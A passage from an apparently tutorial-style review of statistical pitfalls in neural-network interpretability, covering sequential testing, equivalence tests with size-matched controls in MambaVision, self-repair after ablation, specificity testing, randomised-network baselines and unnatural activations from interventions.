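Repeatedly checking a result while the data come in is another form of uncounted testing. If a researcher runs a 5% test after each fifth of the prompts and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however often the researcher checks. A simple version allows an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) after n observations, and these probabilities add up to 0.05 over all n. This version gives wider intervals than a test with a fixed sample size. For circuits in GPT-2 small, with 2,000 samples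 and scores between 0 and 1, its interval was about ±0.07, while a comparable fixed-sample interval would be ±0.03. A version that uses the low variation between scores gave an interval of about ±0.005.

Jung and colleagues' steering study shows that researchers can report their choices openly and still not account for them in the analysis. They first tried two models with 30 random seeds per condition, then continued with the one that responded as intended. They reused all 30 seeds among the 100 in the main experiment, so nearly a third of the data had helped to choose the model. Analyzing only the other 70 seeds would avoid this problem. The researchers also used Holm's method to correct for testing two steering directions at each strength, but they did not correct for testing six strengths, so the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 30%. However, the effects appeared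 in both directions at the two highest strengths, which isolated false positives would be unlikely to produce, and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory.

Preregistration means recording the tests and decision rules before seeing the results. It lets readers see how many tests there were and which ones failed, and it can also cover the controls. *SteerCheck* (2026) preregistered three kinds of control direction and specified which one the researchers considered strongest, so they could not later give most weight to the one that was easiest to beat.

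Gupta and colleagues copied attention patterns in six middle layers between two versions of a model, from before and after its final stage of training. This moved the effect of hints most of the way from one version's level to the other's. They had decided in advance that this change must be more than twice the change from the strongest control set of layers. One model failed this test because some random sets that included layer 17 moved the effect about as far. Gupta and colleagues then realised that layer 17 contained an important head for following hints. They specified 20 new control sets that excluded the layer, and all of them had much smaller effects.

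The new controls support a narrower claim, that the middle layers matter more than layers outside the known mechanism. The second comparison is weaker evidence than a planned one would be, because Gupta and colleagues changed the controls after seeing results on the same items. Without the original rule, readers might not have learned that the first comparison failed.

Rerunning the experiment on new prompts with every choice fixed provides stronger evidence than recording the choices. If the rerun has one main test, it needs no correction for the earlier search, however long that search was. The researcher has to report the result whether or not it supports the earlier finding, as Huang did when a rerun with more prompts weakened a suggestive finding.

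## Testing whether an effect is absent or no larger than a control's

Researchers also use ablation studies to make negative claims, such as that a head plays no part in a task or matters no more than a random head. They often base these claims on a p-value above 0.05. But a high p-value only means the data would not be unusual if there were no difference. A large difference may fit the data just as well, especially if the study has low power.

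Suppose the researcher in the invented example ablates a second head on the same 8 prompts. This lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.05 nats more than ablating the average control does, with a standard error of 0.13 nats. The p-value is about 0.7, but the 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.36 nats. The upper end is 80% of the difference observed for the first head, so the researcher can't conclude that ablating the second head has about the same effect as ablating a control.

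### The equivalence test

To support a negative claim, the researcher needs a test whose null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists. In an equivalence test, the researcher first fixes a margin X, the largest difference that would still count as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least X in either direction. The researcher rejects it and declares equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −X and X.

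The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The first tests whether the difference is above −X, and the second tests whether it is below X. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, so it lies inside the margin exactly when both tests pass. If the true difference is X or more, the second test passes at most 5% of the time, and if it is −X or less, the first test passes at most 5% of the time. Because equivalence requires both tests to pass, the chance of wrongly declaring it is at most 5%.

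For the second head, the 90% interval is 0.05 ± 1.895 × 0.13, or −0.20 to 0.30 nats. This extends beyond the margin of ±0.1 nats, so the test fails. It would have failed even if the observed difference had been zero, because the interval is wider than the whole range from −0.1 to 0.1. If the true difference is zero and the scatter stays the same, the researcher needs about 115 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Shi and colleagues' equivalence test takes equivalence as the null hypothesis, so a small sample helps a circuit to pass it.

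If the claim is only that ablating the target does no more damage than the controls, the researcher can ignore the lower end of the 90% interval and check only whether the upper end is below X.

### Size-matched controls in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used an equivalence test to compare ablations with controls. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence while updating a running summary. Kousar and Zia asked whether ablating a block lowers accuracy because the block's computation is lost, or whether any disturbance of the same size at that point would do the same.

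Kousar and Zia ablated a block by replacing its output x with its average output x̄, which adds the vector Δ = x̄ − x to the activations. As a control, they added the same Δ with its coordinates shuffled, using ten different shuffles for each block. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters the network at the same place, but it no longer has any relation to what the block computed. In a second control, they kept the coordinates in place and flipped the signs of a random half of them. This avoids the extra damage that shuffling might do by moving large values into coordinates that are normally small, but it leaves half of the vector the same as in the real ablation.

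They ran every intervention on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In MambaVision-T, the smallest model, ablating one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled controls lowered it by nearly the same amount. For the block whose ablation had the largest effect, the average shuffled control lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, compared with 1.13 for the real ablation. Without the controls, this block would have seemed the most important in the model, when it may just be in the most sensitive place. Two other blocks received disturbances of about the same relative size, but ablating one lowered accuracy by 0.58 points and ablating the other lowered it by 0.08.

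Averaged over the 12 blocks, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled controls. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin of 0.10 points. Positive values mean the real ablation did more damage. With sign flips, the interval was −0.036 to +0.030.

In MambaVision-B, the largest of the three models tested, the interval was +0.016 to +0.058. It excludes zero and lies inside the margin, so the real ablations did more damage than the controls, but by a negligible amount. A significance test and an equivalence test can both reject their null hypotheses on the same data because those hypotheses are different.

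The result for MambaVision-T concerns the average over blocks. Even with 50,000 images, the 95% intervals for single blocks are about 0.2 points wide, and only one of the 12 lies entirely inside the margin. One block had a significant effect after Holm's correction, and its real ablation did 0.19 points more damage than its controls.

The result also depends on the measure and the images. When Kousar and Zia measured the log-probability of the correct class instead of accuracy, almost every block differed significantly from its controls, by up to about 0.1 nats. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes hardly differed, so they interpret the change in log-probability as a change in the model's confidence. Ablating the first of the 12 blocks seemed no different from a random disturbance on clean photographs, but it did 4.1 points more damage than its controls on images with added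 noise.

### Justifying the margin

Any two interventions count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so the researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results and justify it. Ideally, the margin is the smallest difference that would change the conclusion. For example, to argue that a head plays no part in a task, a researcher could set the margin at a small fraction of the effect of ablating a head known to matter.

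Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the main runs with ten, so they had already seen rough results. They give two reasons. The damage from different shuffles of the same block typically varied over a range of 0.17 points, so a difference below 0.10 is smaller than the difference between two equally good controls. The margin is also 30% of the average damage from ablating one block. They also wanted to know how much the effects vary between training runs, but only one trained version of each model is public.

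The first reason applies better to single blocks than to an average over 12 blocks, because averaging cancels much of the variation between shuffles. The average difference in MambaVision-T would still have passed with a margin of 0.05, so the conclusion does not depend on this choice. Reporting the whole interval lets readers apply a stricter margin.

### Positive controls

A test can also find no difference because it cannot detect one. To rule this out, researchers check that the test detects an effect in a case where they expect one, called a positive control. Kousar and Zia ran their test on two image classifiers that use attention but no Mamba blocks. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation of one layer did 4.2 points more damage than its shuffled controls. In Swin-T, which processes images at several resolutions as MambaVision does, the largest such difference was 1.0 points.

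In some cases, the control did more damage than the ablation. Ablating the first layer of DeiT-Small caused a drop of 1.4 points, while shuffled controls caused a drop of 10.1. These cases also show that the test can distinguish the two interventions, but they are not evidence that the layer's content matters. They suggest that shuffling can be an unusually damaging control.

The positive controls also show that averaging over blocks can hide effects in individual blocks. In Swin-T, 8 of 12 blocks differed significantly from their controls, six in one direction and two in the other. The differences partly cancelled, and the 90% interval for the average was +0.02 to +0.12 points, so Swin-T only just failed the equivalence test. The count of eight is slightly generous, because the intervals account for the choice of images but not for the choice of shuffles. For example, the first block's real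 ablation did 0.32 points more damage than the average of its ten shuffles, but the standard deviation across those shuffles was 1.32 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.42.

A positive control can test the intervention instead of the measurement. In another experiment, Kousar and Zia froze the settings that a Mamba block in MambaVision normally adjusts to its input. Freezing any single block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. They then applied the same code to a small Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, a task that requires the settings to adjust to the input. Its accuracy fell from 19% to zero, so the small effects in MambaVision were not due to code that failed to freeze the settings.

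### Margins for models that ablation barely harms

A fixed margin of 0.10 points is easier to meet when ablation does little damage to begin with. If removing a block costs 0.1 points, it can't do a whole point more damage than its control. To correct for this, Kousar and Zia also compared the differences with the damage itself:

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

The sums are over a model's blocks. For each block, d is the damage from the real ablation, C is the difference between d and the damage from the controls, and v is the part of C² expected from sampling noise. R is 0 if the controls do as much damage as the real ablation in every block, and 1 if the differences are as large as the real ablation's damage. The differences are squared so that positive and negative ones don't cancel.

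| Model | Average damage per block, in points | Blocks that differ significantly from controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

Relative to damage, MambaVision looks much like Swin-T. The main difference is that losing any one block does little damage to MambaVision. Kousar and Zia also set a relative margin, which a model meets if the upper limit for R is below 0.5. MambaVision-T, MambaVision-B and Swin-T met it, while MambaVision-S and DeiT-Small did not. Kousar and Zia added this margin after a reviewer's comments, when they already knew the main results, and treat it as descriptive.

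DeiT-Small's high R comes largely from its first layer, where the shuffled controls did far more damage than the real ablation. Without that layer, R would be about 0.46. Because R ignores the direction of the differences, a high value can mean that the controls were too damaging.

### Heads that seemed not to matter in a model of single cells

Kendiukhov makes a negative claim about Geneformer without an equivalence test. Ablating the 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads that best matched a database of gene links did not significantly lower the model's score, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.94. Ablating 20 random heads significantly lowered the score by 0.007, so the test could detect a change of that size.

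The reported effect sizes allow a rough equivalence test. For the top 20 heads, the upper end of the 90% interval is a drop of about 0.002, well below the 0.007 drop for the random 20. For the top 50, the upper end is nearly 0.005, so ablating them could have done two thirds as much damage as ablating the random 20. The evidence that ablation does no harm is stronger for the top 20 heads than for the top 50.

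The random heads are an unreliable positive control because their effects varied widely. Ablating 10 of them lowered the score by 0.003, which was significant, but ablating 50 lowered it by only 0.0002 (p = 0.35). Of three earlier random sets, only one caused a significant drop. One set of each size is too few to conclude that random heads generally matter more than the top-ranked ones.

Another, simpler explanation for the top-ranked heads' lack of effect may be that many of them come too late in the model to change the score. The score came from the attention patterns in layer 13 of 18, counting from zero, and later computation can't change those patterns. Ablating every head in layer 14 left the score unchanged, as did ablating the blocks of neurons in layers 13 to 15, which also come after layer 13's attention. The match with the database was strongest in the late layers, so many of the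 top-ranked heads were probably there too. Random sets would have included more heads from earlier layers, where ablation can affect the score.

Kendiukhov checked that the ablations changed the model's internal representations and its final output. The top-ranked heads changed the output 23 times as much as random heads did. But late heads could change the output without affecting the attention in layer 13. A positive control for these heads would have to come from the same layers. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, but gives a different reason, that nobody has a realistic case where the true regulatory links are known.

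### Self-repair

Even with a good equivalence test and positive controls, a null result shows only that the output hardly changes when the component is missing. The component may still contribute to the output of the intact model, because other components can make up for its loss. Work on GPT-2 small found backup heads that took over when others were ablated, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) later found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers call this behaviour the Hydra effect or self-repair.

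McGrath and colleagues compared two effects of ablating a layer. The direct effect is how much the logit of the model's preferred next token would change if all other components kept their normal outputs. The total effect is how much it changes when later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred token. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

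They use a small model with output y = x + f to show how repair can completely hide a component's contribution. The component normally passes on its input u, so x = u and the backup f is zero. When the component is ablated, x becomes zero and f becomes u. The output is u in both cases, so the ablation has no effect, even though the intact component supplies the whole output.

How much repair hides can depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They split the harm that remains at the output into

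harm = direct loss − release − backup − normalisation

Release is the gain when heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppress it less. Backup is the extra support from all other components, and normalisation is a small change in how the model scales its final activations. In a 410-million-parameter model, the output ended up about 0.05 logits above its normal value despite a direct loss of 0.5 logits. In a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. A researcher studying the smaller model could find no loss at the output and wrongly conclude that the ablated heads do nothing.

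*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components said to "repair" a model after ablation are doing what they always do, rather than reacting to damage. The researchers gradually varied the signal in neurons that help four language models judge whether statements are true, instead of deleting it. If a later component were a backup that switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution instead changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened. Most of these components opposed the signal in the intact model, and ablation removed what they were opposing.

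Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had added. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a small total effect accurately measures what the model loses when the component is removed, but understates how strongly the component pushes on the output. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, so backups that switch on after an ablation may still exist elsewhere.

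Their study also shows how the replacement value can hide or reverse an effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and higher values push later layers toward the answer "true". Mean ablation sets the activation to about 2, which weakens the right answer in both cases. Zero ablation sets it to 0, below its usual value for false statements, so the model becomes more confident that false statements are false. A researcher who used zero ablation and tested only false statements would conclude that the neuron isn't needed.

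Repair can also build up over several layers, so the result depends on which layer the researcher measures. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models handle ambiguous words, ablating the target heads did more damage than ablating baseline heads. But when the ablated heads were in earlier layers, this difference disappeared by the final layers.

Researchers can uncover a hidden contribution by holding later components at their normal outputs and measuring the direct effect. This works best for components near the end of the network. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though those layers had almost no direct effect, because they act on the output through later layers.

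### Ablating several components together

Researchers can look for redundant components by ablating them in groups. In MambaVision-T, ablating the six attention blocks one at a time reduced performance by amounts that added up to about 3 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered performance by 20.6 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the figures were 1.1 and 3.9. The small effects of ablating single blocks were therefore no evidence that the model would perform as well without all of them.

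Groups of disturbances need their own controls, because several disturbances can do more damage together than separately, regardless of their content. These controls have to preserve how the disturbances combine. Six vectors of length 1 that point the same way have a sum of length 6, but if they are at right angles to each other, the sum has length √6, or about 2.4. If the researcher shuffles each block's disturbance differently, vectors that pointed the same way end up nearly at right angles, and the control is too weak.

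Kousar and Zia therefore also used one shared shuffle for all the blocks at the same stage of the network. For the attention blocks, the control did 4.2 points of damage with separate shuffles and 7.8 with shared ones. The real ablation still did nearly 13 points more damage, so the attention blocks together carry information that the model needs.

For pairs of blocks, the better control changed the conclusion. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine did significantly more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Kousar and Zia tested the four strongest pairs against controls. With separate shuffles, the controls showed almost no extra damage, so the blocks in all four pairs seemed to back each other up. With a shared shuffle, the controls showed most of the extra damage too, and only one pair still clearly exceeded them.

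A large effect from ablating a group of components doesn't show which of them matter or whether they have the same function. It may not even show that the type of component matters. In MambaVision, the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage, so the larger effect of removing the attention blocks could be due to their position.

Ablating a group can also show too small an effect if some of its components work against each other. For example, if a group includes both heads that retrieve a name and heads that suppress it, the effects of removing them can cancel. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues excluded the suppressing heads from the groups they ablated, but this requires identifying those heads first.

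## What a significant effect says about specificity and mechanism

A significance test can support only the claim it tests, but researchers often want to make a stronger one. The table lists four claims about a component from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that each needs beyond the one before it:

| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the behaviour | An effect that differs from zero on held-out data |
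| It changes the behaviour more than control interventions do | The effects of many control draws on the same prompts |
| It changes this behaviour more than it changes others | The effects of the same interventions on other behaviours, with a test of the difference |
| The component performs a stated computation | Interventions whose results the stated computation predicts and rival explanations don't |

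A correlation between a component's activation and a behaviour doesn't establish even the first claim. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such correlations generally can't determine what an intervention will do, because the intervention may push activations in directions in which they never vary on the observed prompts. They illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that their correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after the analysis, but correlations also did poorly across all single-feature ablations that had any effect, predicting the direction of the change correctly in 17%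 to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2 small

Huang's study of GPT-2 small tests the first three claims for the same five heads. The misplaced ablation code described earlier would have undermined all three. The effects it measured were off by 0.067 nats per head on average, more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head. Huang therefore added automatic checks that the corrected code changes only the intended head's numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

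In the main task, a copying task, the model read four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang generated 200 prompts for each task. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition prompts.

Accuracy was a poor measure of damage for both tasks. It was already 0% on the additions, so an ablation couldn't lower it. On copying it was 99.5%, and would fall only if an ablation changed the model's first choice. Huang therefore relied on log-probability, which could fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying, a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 nats on the additions.

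Floors and ceilings can also make an ablation look specific when it isn't. If Huang had measured accuracy, any ablation that harmed copying would have seemed to leave arithmetic intact. A comparison task that is too easy causes the same problem. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 1 logit on every prompt in the target task and by 5 logits on every prompt in the comparison task, and an ablation reduces both leads by 2 logits. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero on the target task but stays at 100% on the comparison task.

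Huang ablated the heads one at a time, chose the five with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts, and tested them on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, ablating the five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The p-value was 0.001 against either set of controls. This is good evidence for the first two claims.

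The evidence for specificity is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and 0.011 for random heads, but random sets of five varied so much that p was 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result either way. The five heads again had a larger effect on copying than the controls (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

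The figures from the first run also imply that ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats (the 0.412-nat effect on copying minus the 0.139-nat difference between the tasks). The same subtraction gives 0.018 nats for random heads. Ablating the five heads therefore did about 14 times as much damage as ablating random heads on copying and about 15 times as much on arithmetic. General damage is a plausible explanation, because four of the five heads are in the first two layers and all later layers build on the output of those layers.

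DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, gave a different result. Its accuracy was 90% on copying and again zero on arithmetic. Ablating the five heads that Huang selected in this model had an average effect of 0.586 nats on held-out copying prompts, compared with 0.080 for random heads. The effect on copying was 0.492 nats larger than the effect on arithmetic, compared with a difference of 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001), so ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct sums by only about 0.09 nats.

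This is evidence of specificity in DistilGPT2, but only relative to arithmetic. The same heads might matter just as much for predicting ordinary English text. A more informative comparison task would use prompts of similar length and wording that the model completes about equally well without copying.

### Testing the difference between two effects

If separate tests find that an ablation has a significant effect on one behaviour but not on another, the ablation isn't necessarily specific to the first, though researchers often claim it is. The two effects may be almost the same size, with one p-value just below 0.05 and the other just above it.

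In the invented example, ablating the target head lowered the log-probability of correct answers to factual questions by 0.70 nats, with a standard error of 0.163 and a p-value of 0.004. Suppose the researcher also ablates it on 8 grammar prompts and finds a mean effect of 0.35 nats, with a standard error of 0.18 and a p-value of about 0.09. The head seems to matter for facts and not for grammar. However, the difference between the effects is 0.35 nats, and since the two sets of prompts are independent, its standard error is

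√(0.163² + 0.18²) = 0.243

This gives t = 1.44 and a p-value of about 0.17. The data are compatible with the head mattering equally for both.

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers compared two effects and could have made the mistake. They tested the difference correctly in 78 of these articles but not in the other 79. In about a third of those 79, the difference was probably significant anyway, but in the rest readers could not tell.

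One of their made-up examples is close to an ablation study. Damage to one brain area significantly impairs animals' spatial memory, while damage to two neighbouring areas does not, and the researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that damage to the first area impairs memory more than damage to the other two.

Showing that an effect is specific takes more data than showing that it exists. If the effects on two behaviours are about equally noisy, their difference has twice the variance of either. If the difference is also half as large as the main effect, the researcher needs about eight times as many prompts per behaviour to detect it with the same power.

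Even a significant difference may have nothing to do with the target, because some behaviours are easier to disrupt than others. If ablating almost any head harms factual recall more than grammar, an ordinary head will look specific to factual recall. The researcher therefore has to compare the target's difference with the controls' difference:

(target's effect on A − target's effect on B) − (controls' effect on A − controls' effect on B)

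Huang's specificity test makes this comparison by ranking the five heads' difference among those of random sets.

### Behaviours measured on different scales

Subtracting the effect on one behaviour from the effect on another assumes that equal changes represent equal damage. In Huang's first run, ablating one of the five heads typically lowered the probability of the correct word from about 44% to 29%, a fall of 15 percentage points. The probability of the correct sum fell from about 0.059% to 0.045%, or 0.014 points. Measured in percentage points, the effect on copying was about a thousand times as large as the effect on arithmetic. In nats, it was only 1.5 times as large. How specific the heads look therefore depends on the scale, and the data don't determine which scale is right.

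Effects measured in nats aren't always comparable across tasks either. The log-probability of a long answer is a sum over its tokens, so the same damage per token produces a larger effect on longer answers. When a model can't do a task at all, the log-probability of the right answer may reflect something other than its ability at the task. A model that guessed evenly among the 39 possible sums would give the right one a probability of 2.6%, over forty times what GPT-2 small gave it. The effect on arithmetic may therefore show only that ablation made the model less likely to answer with a number.

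One way to avoid this problem is to compare the target with controls separately for each behaviour, as the ratios of 14 and 15 do for GPT-2 small. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did about 7 times as much damage as random heads on copying but only 1.6 times as much on arithmetic, which supports the conclusion that they are specific to copying. But such ratios are imprecise when the controls' average effect is close to zero.

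A stronger design is to look for a second component with the opposite pattern. Suppose that ablating head P harms copying more than ablating head Q does, while ablating Q harms arithmetic more than ablating P does. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. It can't be explained by one head being more damaging in general. Each comparison is also within one behaviour, so changing from nats to percentage points can't reverse it for a given prompt.

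### From specificity to a stated computation

A component can be specific to a behaviour without performing the computation that a researcher attributes to it. All of Huang's copying prompts contain a full stop between the first and second lists of words. Ablating a head that only marks the position of the full stop might therefore harm copying but not arithmetic, even though the head doesn't copy anything.

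To tell these two possibilities apart, the researcher needs an intervention whose expected result differs between them. The researcher could replace the head's output with its output on another prompt that has a different fourth word. If the head carries the word to be copied, the model should then tend to produce the other prompt's fourth word. If the head marks the full stop, the replacement should change little, because the full stop is in the same place in both prompts. Huang didn't run such an experiment and doesn't claim that the five heads perform the copying.

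Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same gap for refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more requests, the researcher can conclude that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism, since other interventions might work equally well, or that the effect will persist when users find new ways to get around refusals. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. Their judgment depended on how they read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

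Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a mechanism. For an ablation, one assumption is that it removes all of the targeted information. For an inserted activation, one is that it doesn't switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report that 30 more papers also lacked one, but this adds little evidence because the reviewers judged those papers from titles and abstracts. The ten papers were selected deliberately, so they show that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

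### Errors that more data can and cannot fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with other prompts, random seeds or settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations under consideration fits the network well.
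- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

More data reduce only the first of these, and only in part. More prompts make each estimate more precise, but they don't correct for multiple testing. If the computation for a task is spread across the whole network, so that no small set of heads performs it, more prompts only give a more precise estimate of how badly the best small set fits.

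More data can make a mismatch worse. With the faulty t-test described earlier, for example, an ordinary head becomes more likely to seem exceptional as the researcher adds controls.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output because B still carries the input, and the same holds for setting B to 0. A researcher who looks for a circuit by disabling everything outside it will find that A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output on every possible input, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

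Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does distinguish them. The output changes to 1, but it would stay at 0 if the circuit contained only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. This was easy because the researchers built the network and knew which interventions to try. In a large network, different pathways may be redundant on different prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

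The ablated component may also not be unique. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on each of three sets of activations from image models and paired the features that pointed in the most similar directions. Li then ablated each feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. The changes counted as matching if they differed by at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs matched, depending on the set, and none did when Li shuffled the partners. Ablating a feature can therefore have a large and significant effect even if another training run would have produced no equivalent feature.

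### Comparing a network with randomised copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows how easily standard analyses produce positive results on a network that has learned nothing. The researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive or negative. Without a correction for multiple tests, several correlations were significant. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

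A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is real. Random layers scramble the input without destroying all its information, so a classifier can still recover some of the sentiment. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computes sentiment.

The researchers therefore propose repeating the analysis on many randomised networks and ranking the trained network's result among the results from those networks. They tried this with 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

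The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so the other layers could still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the input word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers. The non-significant sentiment result isn't evidence that the trained layers add nothing, because the difference could still be large.

In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, another small language model. The researchers kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and probes on the last trained layers did clearly better than 38%. If the researchers had compared the trained layers only with guessing, they would have credited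 those layers with all the location information already in the input vectors.

For ablation studies, a fully randomised network is usually too weak a comparison. It can't perform the behaviour, so ablation can't impair it, and almost any effect in the trained network will be larger. The paper suggests alternatives, such as randomising one block of layers or using a copy from partway through training. A partly trained copy that already performs the behaviour would be a more demanding comparison, because ablation could impair that copy too.

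### Effects that depend on unnatural activations

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a mechanistic claim is about the computation of the unmodified model. An intervention shows how the modified model behaves, and that model can work differently if the intervention creates activations that never occur naturally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations that don't occur naturally in the model. Suppose a model's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside it. Grant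 and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations in real networks.

Some of these changes are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. Other changes switch on a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. If this pathway happens to produce the expected answer, the intervention will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

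In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen then altered activations to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she", and checked whether the change persisted when they switched the pathways off.

The hidden pathways mattered most when an algorithm searched for the most effective direction to alter. In the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the algorithm's successes relied mainly on these pathways, except where Liu and Chen kept every neuron within its natural range. An intervention can therefore produce a specific new answer through the wrong mechanism.

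In the pronoun task, two common distance-based measures of how unnatural the altered activation was did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a hidden pathway, probably because a small change was enough to trigger one. It worked better to restrict later neurons to their ranges in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

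In the unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods. It flagged about 30% in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the most obvious directions in a task about singular and plural verbs. The low rates for standard methods are only partly reassuring because, in tests with planted pathways, the check caught at most 2.6% of the cases where each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural. It caught 80% to 94% of the cases where neurons left their natural range. The planted pathways are artificial, so these tests don't show how often similar pathways arise in training.

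### Prediction and control without a unique mechanism

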